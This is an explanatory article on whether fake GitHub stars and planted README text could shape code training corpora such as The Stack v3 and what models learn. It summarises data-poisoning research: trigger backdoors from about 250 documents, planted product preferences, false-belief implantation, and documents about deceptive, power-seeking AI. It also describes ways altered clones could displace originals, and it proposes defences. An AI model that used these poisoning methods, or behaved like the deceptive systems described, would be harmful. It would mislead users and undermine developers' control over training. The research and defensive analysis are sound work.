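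### What does GitHub do about fake stars?

GitHub's Acceptable Use Policies forbid fake accounts, automated starring and activity done in return for rewards. GitHub has removed many of the accounts that StarScout flagged, and their stars have often disappeared too. In the first version, the campaign repositories still online in October 2024 had received a median of 171 stars, but only 96 remained.

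But the removals were uneven. One phishing repository lost almost all of its 149 suspected fake stars, while the repository that later added a malware link still had 175 of its 197 after a year. The team also found malicious repositories that could still be downloaded after losing all their stars. They suspect that GitHub removes known fake accounts without always checking what the accounts were promoting, and they suggest using fake stars to help find malware.

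He and colleagues reported 130 phishing repositories to GitHub, and none was accessible by August 2025. They did not report every repository that StarScout flagged, because of the risk of false accusations. They propose that GitHub leave suspicious stars out of the public count, or give more weight to stars from active developers and people who use the software. Either change would make it harder to inflate the count using accounts that do little except give stars.

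The security company Socket has a tool that warns developers about software with suspicious stars. When Socket checked about two million lists of the software components its customers used, the tool raised alerts for 283, or about one in 7,000. This fits the finding that few repositories with fake-star campaigns are also in package registries.

### Can outsiders still detect fake stars?

To detect fake stars, people outside GitHub need data on which accounts starred which repositories. GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026), published on 30 June, announced that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to see which accounts had starred it. Previously, programs could request this list for any public repository through GitHub's star API. GitHub said the restriction was meant to protect its users.

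The lists did cause privacy problems. In *The New GitHub Star History API*, Tianzhou describes how spammers used them to find people's profiles and collect public email addresses. He had received such spam himself. He also runs Star History, a website that charts how repositories gain stars, and the restriction broke its charts. Requests for other people's repositories returned a "Not Found" message, according to Star History's *GitHub Has Restricted Access to Star Data* (2026).

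In September, GitHub restored part of the data by introducing a way to get star counts over time without learning who gave the stars (*New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data*, 2026). Tianzhou says the new service gives weekly totals and daily counts going back to the repository's creation. The old service stopped after 40,000 stars, so his charts for larger repositories relied partly on estimates. The new one also needs far fewer requests for popular repositories, because it groups stars by week instead of listing every account. GitHub says in a summary of its engineering work that the design also avoids "unbounded database work".

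Daily counts make sudden jumps easier to see, but legitimate promotion can cause jumps too. Neither of StarScout's signals would work with daily counts, because the low-activity signal requires each account's history and the lockstep signal requires the names of accounts that star several repositories together.

StarScout gets this information from GH Archive, not from the lists that GitHub restricted, so its method can still work as long as the public activity log continues to identify the accounts behind new stars. Researchers who relied on the restricted lists to check a particular repository now need its owner's cooperation or another source of data. OSS Insight, a public service for exploring star data, is also due to close on 4 December 2026, according to its *Stargazers history*. It plans to keep the site as a read-only archive and offer its dataset for download.

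## Would bought stars change what a corpus contains?

For most repositories, bought stars would make no difference to The Stack v3, which accepts repositories with no stars. If the student bought 200 stars for her weather library, the corpus would include the same README as it would without them. Bought stars could matter only for forks, for files with near-duplicates, and for developers who later apply their own star threshold.

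### Forks and star thresholds

A few bought stars could get a fork past v3's five-star minimum, but there is little reason to buy them, because the same files could go in a new repository, which needs no stars. The rule does keep out careless mass copying. TechRadar's *GitHub under attack* describes an earlier wave of malware in which attackers forked repositories thousands of times, affecting more than 100,000 repositories. v3 would have excluded forks like these unless each had at least five stars.

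Star thresholds are easier to exploit. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) made this point about models that suggest code as a programmer types. Developers typically trained these models on popular repositories, and about 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 in Python. Schuster and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that an attacker could get a repository into the training data by starring it from many accounts. They studied what happens once the altered files are there. At the prices He and colleagues found in 2024, 600 stars would have cost between $60 and about $970.

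Even so, repositories with bought stars would probably make up a small part of such a corpus. Only 1,783 of the repositories that StarScout linked to fake-star campaigns were still online in January 2025. If all of these had passed PolyCoder's 50-star threshold, they would have made up about 1.2% of a corpus the size of PolyCoder's. StarScout misses some campaigns, so the true share could be higher, but a newer corpus would also have more legitimate repositories above the threshold.

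GitHub's removal of fake stars also helps: by October 2024, it had left the median surviving campaign repository with too few stars to meet The Pile's threshold. But removals help only if they happen before the crawl, so a developer who applies a star threshold to The Stack v3 in 2027 would still count fake stars that GitHub had deleted since 2025.

Adding other conditions to a star threshold makes a filter harder to pass. For example, ByteDance's requirement of 100 days of activity would have excluded most repositories with fake-star campaigns, however many stars they had.

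### Could an altered copy replace the original?

Suppose someone copies the student's repository into a new one, rewrites a paragraph of the README and buys 50 stars. The two READMEs are still near-duplicates, and the tie-break rule keeps the altered one because the student's repository has no stars. A model therefore learns a stranger's description of her software, even though nobody broke into her account or tampered with the dataset.

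The rule would work this way only if the copy and its stars are still on GitHub when the crawler arrives. The README must also pass the filters, be similar enough to the original to count as a near-duplicate, and come from the repository with the most stars in its cluster.

Most repositories with fake-star campaigns would fail the first test because few stay online. Other malicious copies vary in how long they last. TechRadar reports that GitHub automatically blocks most cloned packages and that about 1% survive. Arctic Wolf's *Fake GitHub Repositories Deliver BoryptGrab Lineage Infostealer* covers 292 fake repositories, 78 of which were still active when the security company analysed them.

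Nearly all of this evidence concerns malware. GitHub would have less reason to remove a copy that changed only the claims in the README, especially if the original's license allowed copying. Nobody seems to have measured how long such copies stay up.

The next condition is similarity. If someone inserts 20 words into the middle of a 500-word README, the two versions share 492 of 520 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.95. The Stack v3 would keep only one of them. OpenCoder's stricter method would have about a 1% chance of matching them, so it would normally keep both.

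A larger rewrite can make the two READMEs too different to count as duplicates. *The rise of malicious repositories on GitHub* describes a fake copy whose README no longer explained how to build the software. Someone had also used a language model to rewrite the description, which removed many technical details. Suppose the missing instructions were 100 words of a 500-word README and the rewritten description replaced another 100. The similarity would be about 0.50, and v3 would keep both READMEs regardless of their stars. Bought stars can therefore remove an original only if the copy repeats most of it. A very different README can enter the corpus without any stars, but the original stays too.

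The filters would probably stop few of these copies. A copied README has much the same form as the original, and it usually gets the same license label if the copier keeps the license text. A malware scan like the one for v2 may miss a README that only links to a malicious download, and the steps Hugging Face lists for v3 don't include such a scan.

Finally, the copy needs more stars than any other repository in the cluster. Buying enough stars to outrank a project with 20,000 would be expensive and conspicuous. Nobody would need to pay to outrank the student's repository, because that would take only one star, which a friend could give. Paying for stars would therefore make the most difference when the original has tens or hundreds.

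### The 10,000 cloned repositories

People copy repositories and alter their READMEs on a large scale. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, Orchid (2026) describes searching Bing for one of their own projects and finding somebody else's copy. The copy had the same name, description and commit history, and listed Orchid as a contributor. The only change was a new link in the README to an archive containing a Trojan, a malicious program disguised as something useful.

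Orchid then wrote a script to look for similar repositories in GitHub's public activity log. The first version used filters that were too narrow and found only 14. A broader search found 40,000 frequently updated repositories, of which 10,000 matched the pattern. According to Orchid, all 10,000 linked to a Trojan. VirusTotal, which runs many virus scanners at once, found nothing wrong with the link to an archive but detected the Trojan in the archive itself.

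Several details fit the displacement argument. The clones were not forks, so v3's five-star rule would not have excluded them. They copied new projects rather than popular ones, so the originals probably had few stars. A README with one added link would usually be a near-duplicate of the original. Some of the clones had existed for more than a year by June 2026, so they could have been public during v3's crawl in 2025.

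But Orchid did not check whether any of the clones had entered a training corpus and does not mention bought stars. Orchid thinks the clones were meant to spread malware through search results. Even the oldest clones may not have had altered READMEs when the crawl took place. The script found only clones that were still online, so its results don't show what share GitHub had already removed.

In v3, a clone with no stars would normally lose to its original, because the older repository wins if everything else is equal. The v2 rule favored the latest commit instead, so a frequently updated clone with no stars could have beaten an inactive original.

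GitHub deleted the 10,000 repositories within hours of the article's publication, according to Orchid Files' *What does GitHub’s security team even do?*. Orchid ran the script again that day and found more clones, which were still online a month later. GitHub can evidently remove clones quickly once somebody lists them, but doesn't always find others itself.

Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports a malware operation of similar size, with about 7,600 repositories. The two sets of repositories may overlap. More than 800 of the 7,600 posed as add-ons for AI agents, and these appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogs. The fake add-ons peaked in April 2026, eight months after the v3 crawl, so they matter more for future corpora.

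### Has anyone checked a corpus?

No published study appears to have matched repositories with suspected fake stars to a training corpus. The Stack v2 would be a poor choice for such a study, because its files date from September 2023 or earlier and most known fake-star campaigns took place in 2024.

The closest work is by Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, who traced the origins of files in v2. They used World of Code, a research archive that covers the history of nearly all public repositories. For each of 583 million distinct files, they looked for the repository with the earliest commit containing exactly the same text. About 90 million files, or 15%, had appeared in more than one project. For 67% of these, the repository listed in The Stack v2 was not the earliest one. (The paper's summary gives 64%, but the counts in its table support 67%.)

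Jahanshahi and Mockus call these origins misidentified, although v2's developers chose to prefer popular repositories to the earliest ones. The result shows that a corpus often attributes a file to someone who copied it, even when nobody has manipulated any stars. The copies were identical, so the choice of repository didn't change the text of the files, but it could change the license listed for them. About 2.9 million files that v2 listed as permissively licensed or as having no license came from projects with restrictive licenses.

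A similar comparison could settle the question about bought stars for v3. StarScout's code and data are public, and Hugging Face gives the star count, creation date and near-duplicate clusters for each repository in the full corpus. Researchers could first count the repositories in the corpus that had fake-star campaigns. They could then subtract the suspected fake stars, apply the tie-break rule again and count how often it chose a different file. Comparing the text of the old and new choices would show whether fake stars had changed the text or only its source.

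Most of this would require only the metadata, not the file contents. But researchers would first need to run StarScout on data from January to August 2025. They would also need to account for fake stars that GitHub had removed before the crawl, to avoid subtracting them twice. StarScout's minimum of 50 suspected fakes is a more serious problem, because a single star can break a tie.

Researchers could also search the full v3 corpus for the clones on Orchid's published list to see which ones the crawler had copied and whether their READMEs already contained the added links. This would test whether altered copies enter a corpus, even if none of them had bought stars.

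### What could dataset builders do?

The simplest defense is to move the repository's creation date from the end of the tie-break rule to the start. The rule would then choose an older original over a new copy, however many stars the copy had. All the files in a repository share its creation date, so this would also keep a project's files together, which was why Lozhkov and colleagues preferred popular repositories.

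But the oldest repository isn't always the source of a file. If the owner of a repository from 2015 copied the student's README last week, the copy would rank above hers. The oldest version may also be out of date. Jahanshahi and Mockus found newer versions of 17% of the files in v2. Judging by the commit messages, about 17% of the files with newer versions had received bug fixes.

Tracing each file to its earliest commit would solve the problem of the 2015 repository. Cloned repositories are harder, because clones like those Orchid found contain the original's commits with the same dates. For an unchanged file, this affects only the source and license. For an altered README, the history would usually show that the new version came later, though commit dates aren't proof because whoever makes a commit can set its date.

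This defense also requires much more data. Without revision histories in v3, Hugging Face would have to match the dataset's files to an archive such as World of Code. About 2.5% of the sampled v2 files matched no commit in that archive. Jahanshahi and Mockus also propose replacing old files with newer versions from any repository, to include bug fixes. Without a check on who made the change, this could replace an original README with an altered one.

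Builders could keep using stars but ignore suspicious ones. Wrongly ignoring an honest project's stars would do less harm than publicly accusing it of buying them, since the project would only lose some tie-breaks. StarScout would still miss the small purchases that could decide ties between obscure repositories. Using forks instead would not solve the problem, because Schuster and colleagues found services that claimed to sell those too.

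Delaying the snapshot would give GitHub more time to remove malicious repositories, but it would make the corpus less current. Builders could instead check again just before release and drop repositories that have disappeared. The crawl for v3 ended in August 2025 and the dataset came out in 2026, so there was time for a second check. Judging by the deletion rates in StarScout's data, such a check would remove most repositories with fake-star campaigns and few others.

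Orchid reports that GitHub allows 5,000 requests an hour with one access token, so checking 224 million repositories one at a time would take about five years. Builders could avoid most of this work by checking only the repositories whose stars had decided which near-duplicate to keep when the wording differed. After removing a repository, they would also have to choose again among the near-duplicates. Otherwise, they would delete the altered README without restoring the original.

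Removing stars from the tie-break rule would stop bought stars from displacing any file, but builders would need another way to choose. A random choice would give a single clone an even chance against the original, and it could split up a project's files. Ranking by creation date usually avoids both problems but may keep older code. It is hard to say how much a model would lose from this, because the published ablations tested star thresholds, not tie-break rules.

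## Can claims planted in repository text change what a model says?

Suppose the student's README claims that her weather library is the fastest of its kind, and a company trains a model on a corpus that includes it. The model might later repeat her sentence word for word. It might also recommend her library as the fastest when a programmer asks for advice. These effects are different because a model can memorize a sentence without using it to answer questions. Research on data poisoning, which means placing text in training data to change a model's behavior, often studies a third effect, in which the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, called a trigger.

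A seeded claim is a statement that someone publishes so that future models will learn it. It succeeds only if it changes a model's ordinary answers, and experiments on recitation and triggers can't settle whether it does.

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, in which developers train the model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and often on pairs of answers with the better one labeled. To change what such a model says, planted text has to affect it during pretraining, and that effect has to last through post-training.

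### Do models recite repository text?

The best-known case involves text that researchers published to keep files out of training. BIG-bench is a large collection of tests for language models, stored in a public GitHub repository. A model trained on the tests may score well just by reproducing memorized answers. The researchers therefore put a canary string, a unique sequence of 32 hexadecimal digits, in the test files so that developers could find and exclude them. There are 16³² possible sequences of that length, so a model that produces the right one without searching the web was almost certainly trained on text containing it.

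*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, more recently, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have produced the BIG-bench canary string. This doesn't prove that any of them trained on the BIG-bench repository, because the string also appears in other researchers' benchmarks and in blog posts about testing AI, where a web crawl could have collected it. According to the same post, Dave Orr confirmed that Google doesn't filter out text with canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmarks. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini adds that Google looks for the test questions themselves. A Gemini model could therefore reproduce the string even if its training data contained few of the questions.

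Recalled code is better evidence that repository text reached a model than a recalled short string, because people are less likely to paste long stretches of test code into a blog post. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports a test of GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 without post-training, on 19 BIG-bench tasks. The model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of them, including a task on simple arithmetic, though the code could still have come from copies in other repositories. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) also lists BIG-bench as a benchmark that leaked into GPT-4's training data, citing OpenAI.

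The BIG-bench researchers used the canary string to ask developers to leave their files out of training data. A program could check for the string with one line of code, but text containing it still ended up in the training data of several leading models. This shows how little control a repository's owner has over whether its text is used for training. It can't show that a model would repeat a README's claims as facts, because the string makes no claims.

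### How many documents does a trigger need?

Early poisoning research used small models. In 2020, for example, Schuster and colleagues studied how altered repository files affected code completion. Later work examined the large web collections used to train chatbots. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for one of its regular public snapshots. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues combined this figure with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an open training set to estimate that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of the set through Wikipedia alone.

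Zhang and colleagues then tested a smaller share of poisoned text. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and put the models through post-training. Afterwards, a trigger that made the models produce gibberish still worked, as did one that made most of them repeat private instructions. The gibberish trigger worked even in versions with only 0.001% poisoned text. A trigger meant to switch off the models' safety training had no measurable effect on safety after post-training.

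Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of poisoned text in the training data hardly matters. If an attack required 0.1% of the data, poisoning a model trained on a trillion tokens would take a billion tokens, which few attackers could place. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

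The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure this, the team used perplexity, which is higher the less probable each token in a text is. They considered a rise of more than 50 after the trigger a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a very different share of each model's training text:

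| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share in the 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. The pattern also held for a trigger that switched a model's output from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when the team varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. The same was true in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

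Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive realistic post-training. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language trigger slowly weakened. They studied simple behaviors, and more complex ones may need more examples. They put the documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether a crawler would collect such text or a corpus's filters would keep it.

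Planting a claim in 250 READMEs might not make a model recommend a library, even if the same number of documents can train it to respond to a trigger phrase. A trigger phrase is rare or absent in the rest of the training text, so little or no other text affects how the model continues after it. But a claim about software may have to compete with reviews, comparisons and other projects' documentation.

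*Poison with Style* (2026), a newer study of triggers that make models write insecure code, uses more than 100,000 samples of code, not README prose, from The Stack. The researchers took them from the published dataset and did not try to get a new repository into it.

### Can planted text change ordinary answers?

Zhang and colleagues also tested planted claims that need no trigger. They wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer, and chose the wrong answer for every factual one. The planted texts were short dialogues in which an assistant favored the chosen side. After post-training, the models favored that side more often than clean models did on both kinds of comparison, including in questions the team had kept out of training. The dialogues made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens. If the team divided them evenly, each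 comparison had about a million tokens, as many as 2,000 READMEs of 500 tokens each.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested three pairs of companies from that study more thoroughly. They trained models of five sizes with planted text that favored one company in each pair, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations. They then gave each model two answers that differed only in which company they favored, and checked which one it assigned a higher probability. An unbiased model would favor each company about half the time. Each cell in the table gives the result for a clean model, then the result with 0.1% planted text.

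| Model size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% → 73.9% | 56.5% → 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% → 73.0% | 54.8% → 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% → 71.5% | 51.3% → 54.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the planted text had a clear effect on models of every size. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in the larger models, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest and 14% in the largest. A remaining gap of two or three points may be partly chance, since the test used only 20 unseen question-and-answer pairs for each pair of companies.

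Graf and colleagues report the planted text as a share, but their results suggest that the number of planted tokens matters more, as it did for triggers. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so it is possible to estimate the number:

| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Estimated planted tokens | Change before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
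| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

Models with about the same number of planted tokens changed by about the same amount, even though the planted share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. Adding more data to a corpus may therefore protect a model less than the drop in planted share suggests, at least before post-training. For scale, 280,000 tokens is about as much text as 560 short READMEs.

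The format of the text also mattered. The results above come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, much like the conversations used in post-training. Graf and colleagues also tried versions without the speaker labels. These worked just as well before fine-tuning, but afterwards had no effect in the two largest models (+0.1 and −0.3 points). Even without the labels, the text was still a question followed by an answer. A README seldom has that form, so if the trend holds, its claims would be even less likely to survive post-training.

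It is unclear why Zhang and colleagues found a lasting effect in models of up to 7 billion parameters while Graf and colleagues found almost none at 1.3 billion. The amount of text can't explain the difference, because Graf and colleagues used far more text for each comparison at the 0.1% rate. They used newer post-training data, which may be better at removing planted preferences, but neither team tested this.

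### How firmly does a model hold a planted claim?

A model may stop repeating a planted claim as soon as somebody questions it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model that had already been post-trained, using 24 false claims. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

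The training worked well for plausible claims. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F also used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. It usually stuck to the claim when the researchers told it that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against the claim for four rounds. Slocum and colleagues call this kind of consistent behavior "belief".

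Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. One model had learned the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. It used this law to solve physics problems but could point out the error when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. Whether a planted claim appears in a model's answer can therefore depend on how the question is asked.

Models seem to resolve conflicts between claims partly by how often each one appears and partly by how trustworthy its source looks. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier studies for both. This would make it hard to plant a false claim about a famous library, because thousands of other texts describe it. But if the student's text is the only one about her library, the model has nothing to weigh against her claim that it is the fastest, except perhaps general knowledge about how often owners say such things.

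But Slocum and colleagues used far more text than one owner would normally write. Even if The Stack v3 contains around 110 million READMEs, as estimated, 40,000 of them would be one in every 2,700. The study's documents also made up half of the training text in a short final stage, with no post-training to weaken the effect. A README appears much earlier in training, among trillions of other tokens.

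Some newer evidence suggests that factual claims can survive post-training. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), researchers taught a model false facts before post-training, then transferred the changes to the post-trained version, where the claims still had an effect. They infer that post-training mostly changes other things. To check that their method resembles real training, they used 200,000 example conversations, far fewer than a commercial model would receive. The method also starts from documents written to teach a fact, so it doesn't show that a claim in ordinary repository text would last as long.

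*Layer of Truth* (2025) raises a related concern about models that developers keep updating with new text. Repeated misinformation might gradually overwrite a fact the model has learned, even if each update contains only a little misinformation.

### Does text about AI change how a model behaves?

Planted text might also change how a model acts, for example if much of its training data describes AI systems that deceive people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They added synthetic documents about AI to some models' training data, making up about 1% of it. One set described AI systems that behaved well in difficult situations, and the other described systems that deceived people or tried to gain power. The team also trained a model on data with most text about AI removed.

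The models then chose between an acceptable and a harmful action in 4,174 scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
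| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, even in scenarios that no document covered. Harmful examples had a much smaller effect, and only when the documents matched the questions. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on harmful examples also behaved better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct bad behavior that the model has already learned to represent. However, when they added the harmful documents only near the end of pretraining, the harmful effect persisted after post-training.

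The timing matters for repositories because AI developers choose what goes into the final stages of training, and READMEs rarely pass the strict selection that some developers use for those stages. Each main experiment also added 5.5 billion tokens of text, as much as 11 million short READMEs. The tests were simple choices between two actions. The team did only one training run of each kind, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

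Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects can be easy to undo. They invented a trading company in which a model chooses which ship to send. They trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter with rules for making fair choices, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the fairest ship was also the most profitable, so the examples didn't reveal whether to follow fairness or profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

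The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that put profit first, and after that the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Baines and colleagues give the length of the 164 examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. Either way, they affected the model's behavior more than thousands of times as much text did. The largest model in these tests had about 110 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to very small models.

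In conversation, the model could still recall the charter and expressed support for it about as often as before. In a related experiment with a different model and training method, the model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose profit anyway. This is direct evidence that a model can recite and even endorse a text without acting on it. Questions about the charter alone would have suggested that the planted documents had worked.

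Model developers also study this kind of training. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers added reflections on values to about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares training on documents about compassion for animals with question-and-answer training on the same theme. In both cases, the developers controlled how much of this text the model was trained on, which a repository owner can't do.

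### Has anyone tested READMEs?

None of these experiments on claims or behavior planted text in a README or sent planted text through a real GitHub crawl. The nearest study to use READMEs, *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), added harmful instructions to 500 real ones, but it tested AI agents that read the files while carrying out a task. An agent can follow an instruction in a single README without having trained on it, so the results don't show what a model would learn from the same file in pretraining.

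Graf and colleagues did estimate how often planted text survives on its way into a corpus, but for comments on web pages. In their sample, 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted in a simulation, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters:

chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The figure doesn't apply to GitHub. A repository's owner controls the whole README and doesn't need a comment form, and The Stack's Markdown filters are much looser than those used in this estimate.

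Deduplication would be a bigger obstacle for READMEs than for comments. Graf and colleagues found that it made no difference to comments, probably because each one was on a different page. If somebody published the same README in 1,000 repositories, The Stack v3 would keep one. Deduplication also weakens the comparison between READMEs and the text that Graf and colleagues planted. They used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies. If these averaged about 50 tokens, the largest model was trained on each one around 260 times, even at the lowest rate of planted text. A claim in the one remaining README wouldn't be repeated that often in training unless the developers trained on the file for many epochs or other sites carried it too.

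Deduplication doesn't remove separate texts that make the same claim in different words. Slocum and colleagues found that variety was a main reason models learned claims so effectively from their documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, but in tests by Graf and colleagues, about two thirds of planted claims survived the rewriting. Rewriting can also make a claim look more like ordinary text by removing odd wording that a filter might catch.

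The student's single README contributes 500 tokens per epoch, far less than anything these studies tested. Even the smallest model with the lowest rate of planted text was trained on about 26,000 planted tokens, and that model's preference moved by only three points before fine-tuning.

### Who publishes text for future models?

One public project from May 2026 calls on people to damage future models by uploading poisoned repositories to GitHub. No published study appears to have measured whether this has affected any model.

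Others have friendlier aims. One person wrote *An open letter to ChatGPT*, a page hosted on GitHub's service for personal websites, fully expecting companies to use it as training data. If a later model could discuss the letter, it might have learned about it in training or found the page through a web search. To find out which, someone would have to ask the model with search turned off, and preferably compare its answer with one from a version trained before the letter appeared.

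A claim about who wrote a program could lose the author's name before training begins. *The thorny problem of authorship in a world of AI* quotes the developer Justine Tunney, who complains that Claude had no idea what code she had written, although she had published a great deal of it. She suspects that AI developers remove authors' names as personal information. That would fit The Stack's training set, where StarPII replaces the names it finds with placeholders.

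To find out more reliably what lasts, Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies put harmless triggers in their own training data at different rates and check which ones still work in the finished model. The same method would suit planted claims. A developer could add invented facts about imaginary software to a few thousand READMEs, varying the number of copies. After post-training, the developer could test whether the model recites the sentences and, separately, whether it uses the facts when someone asks for advice.
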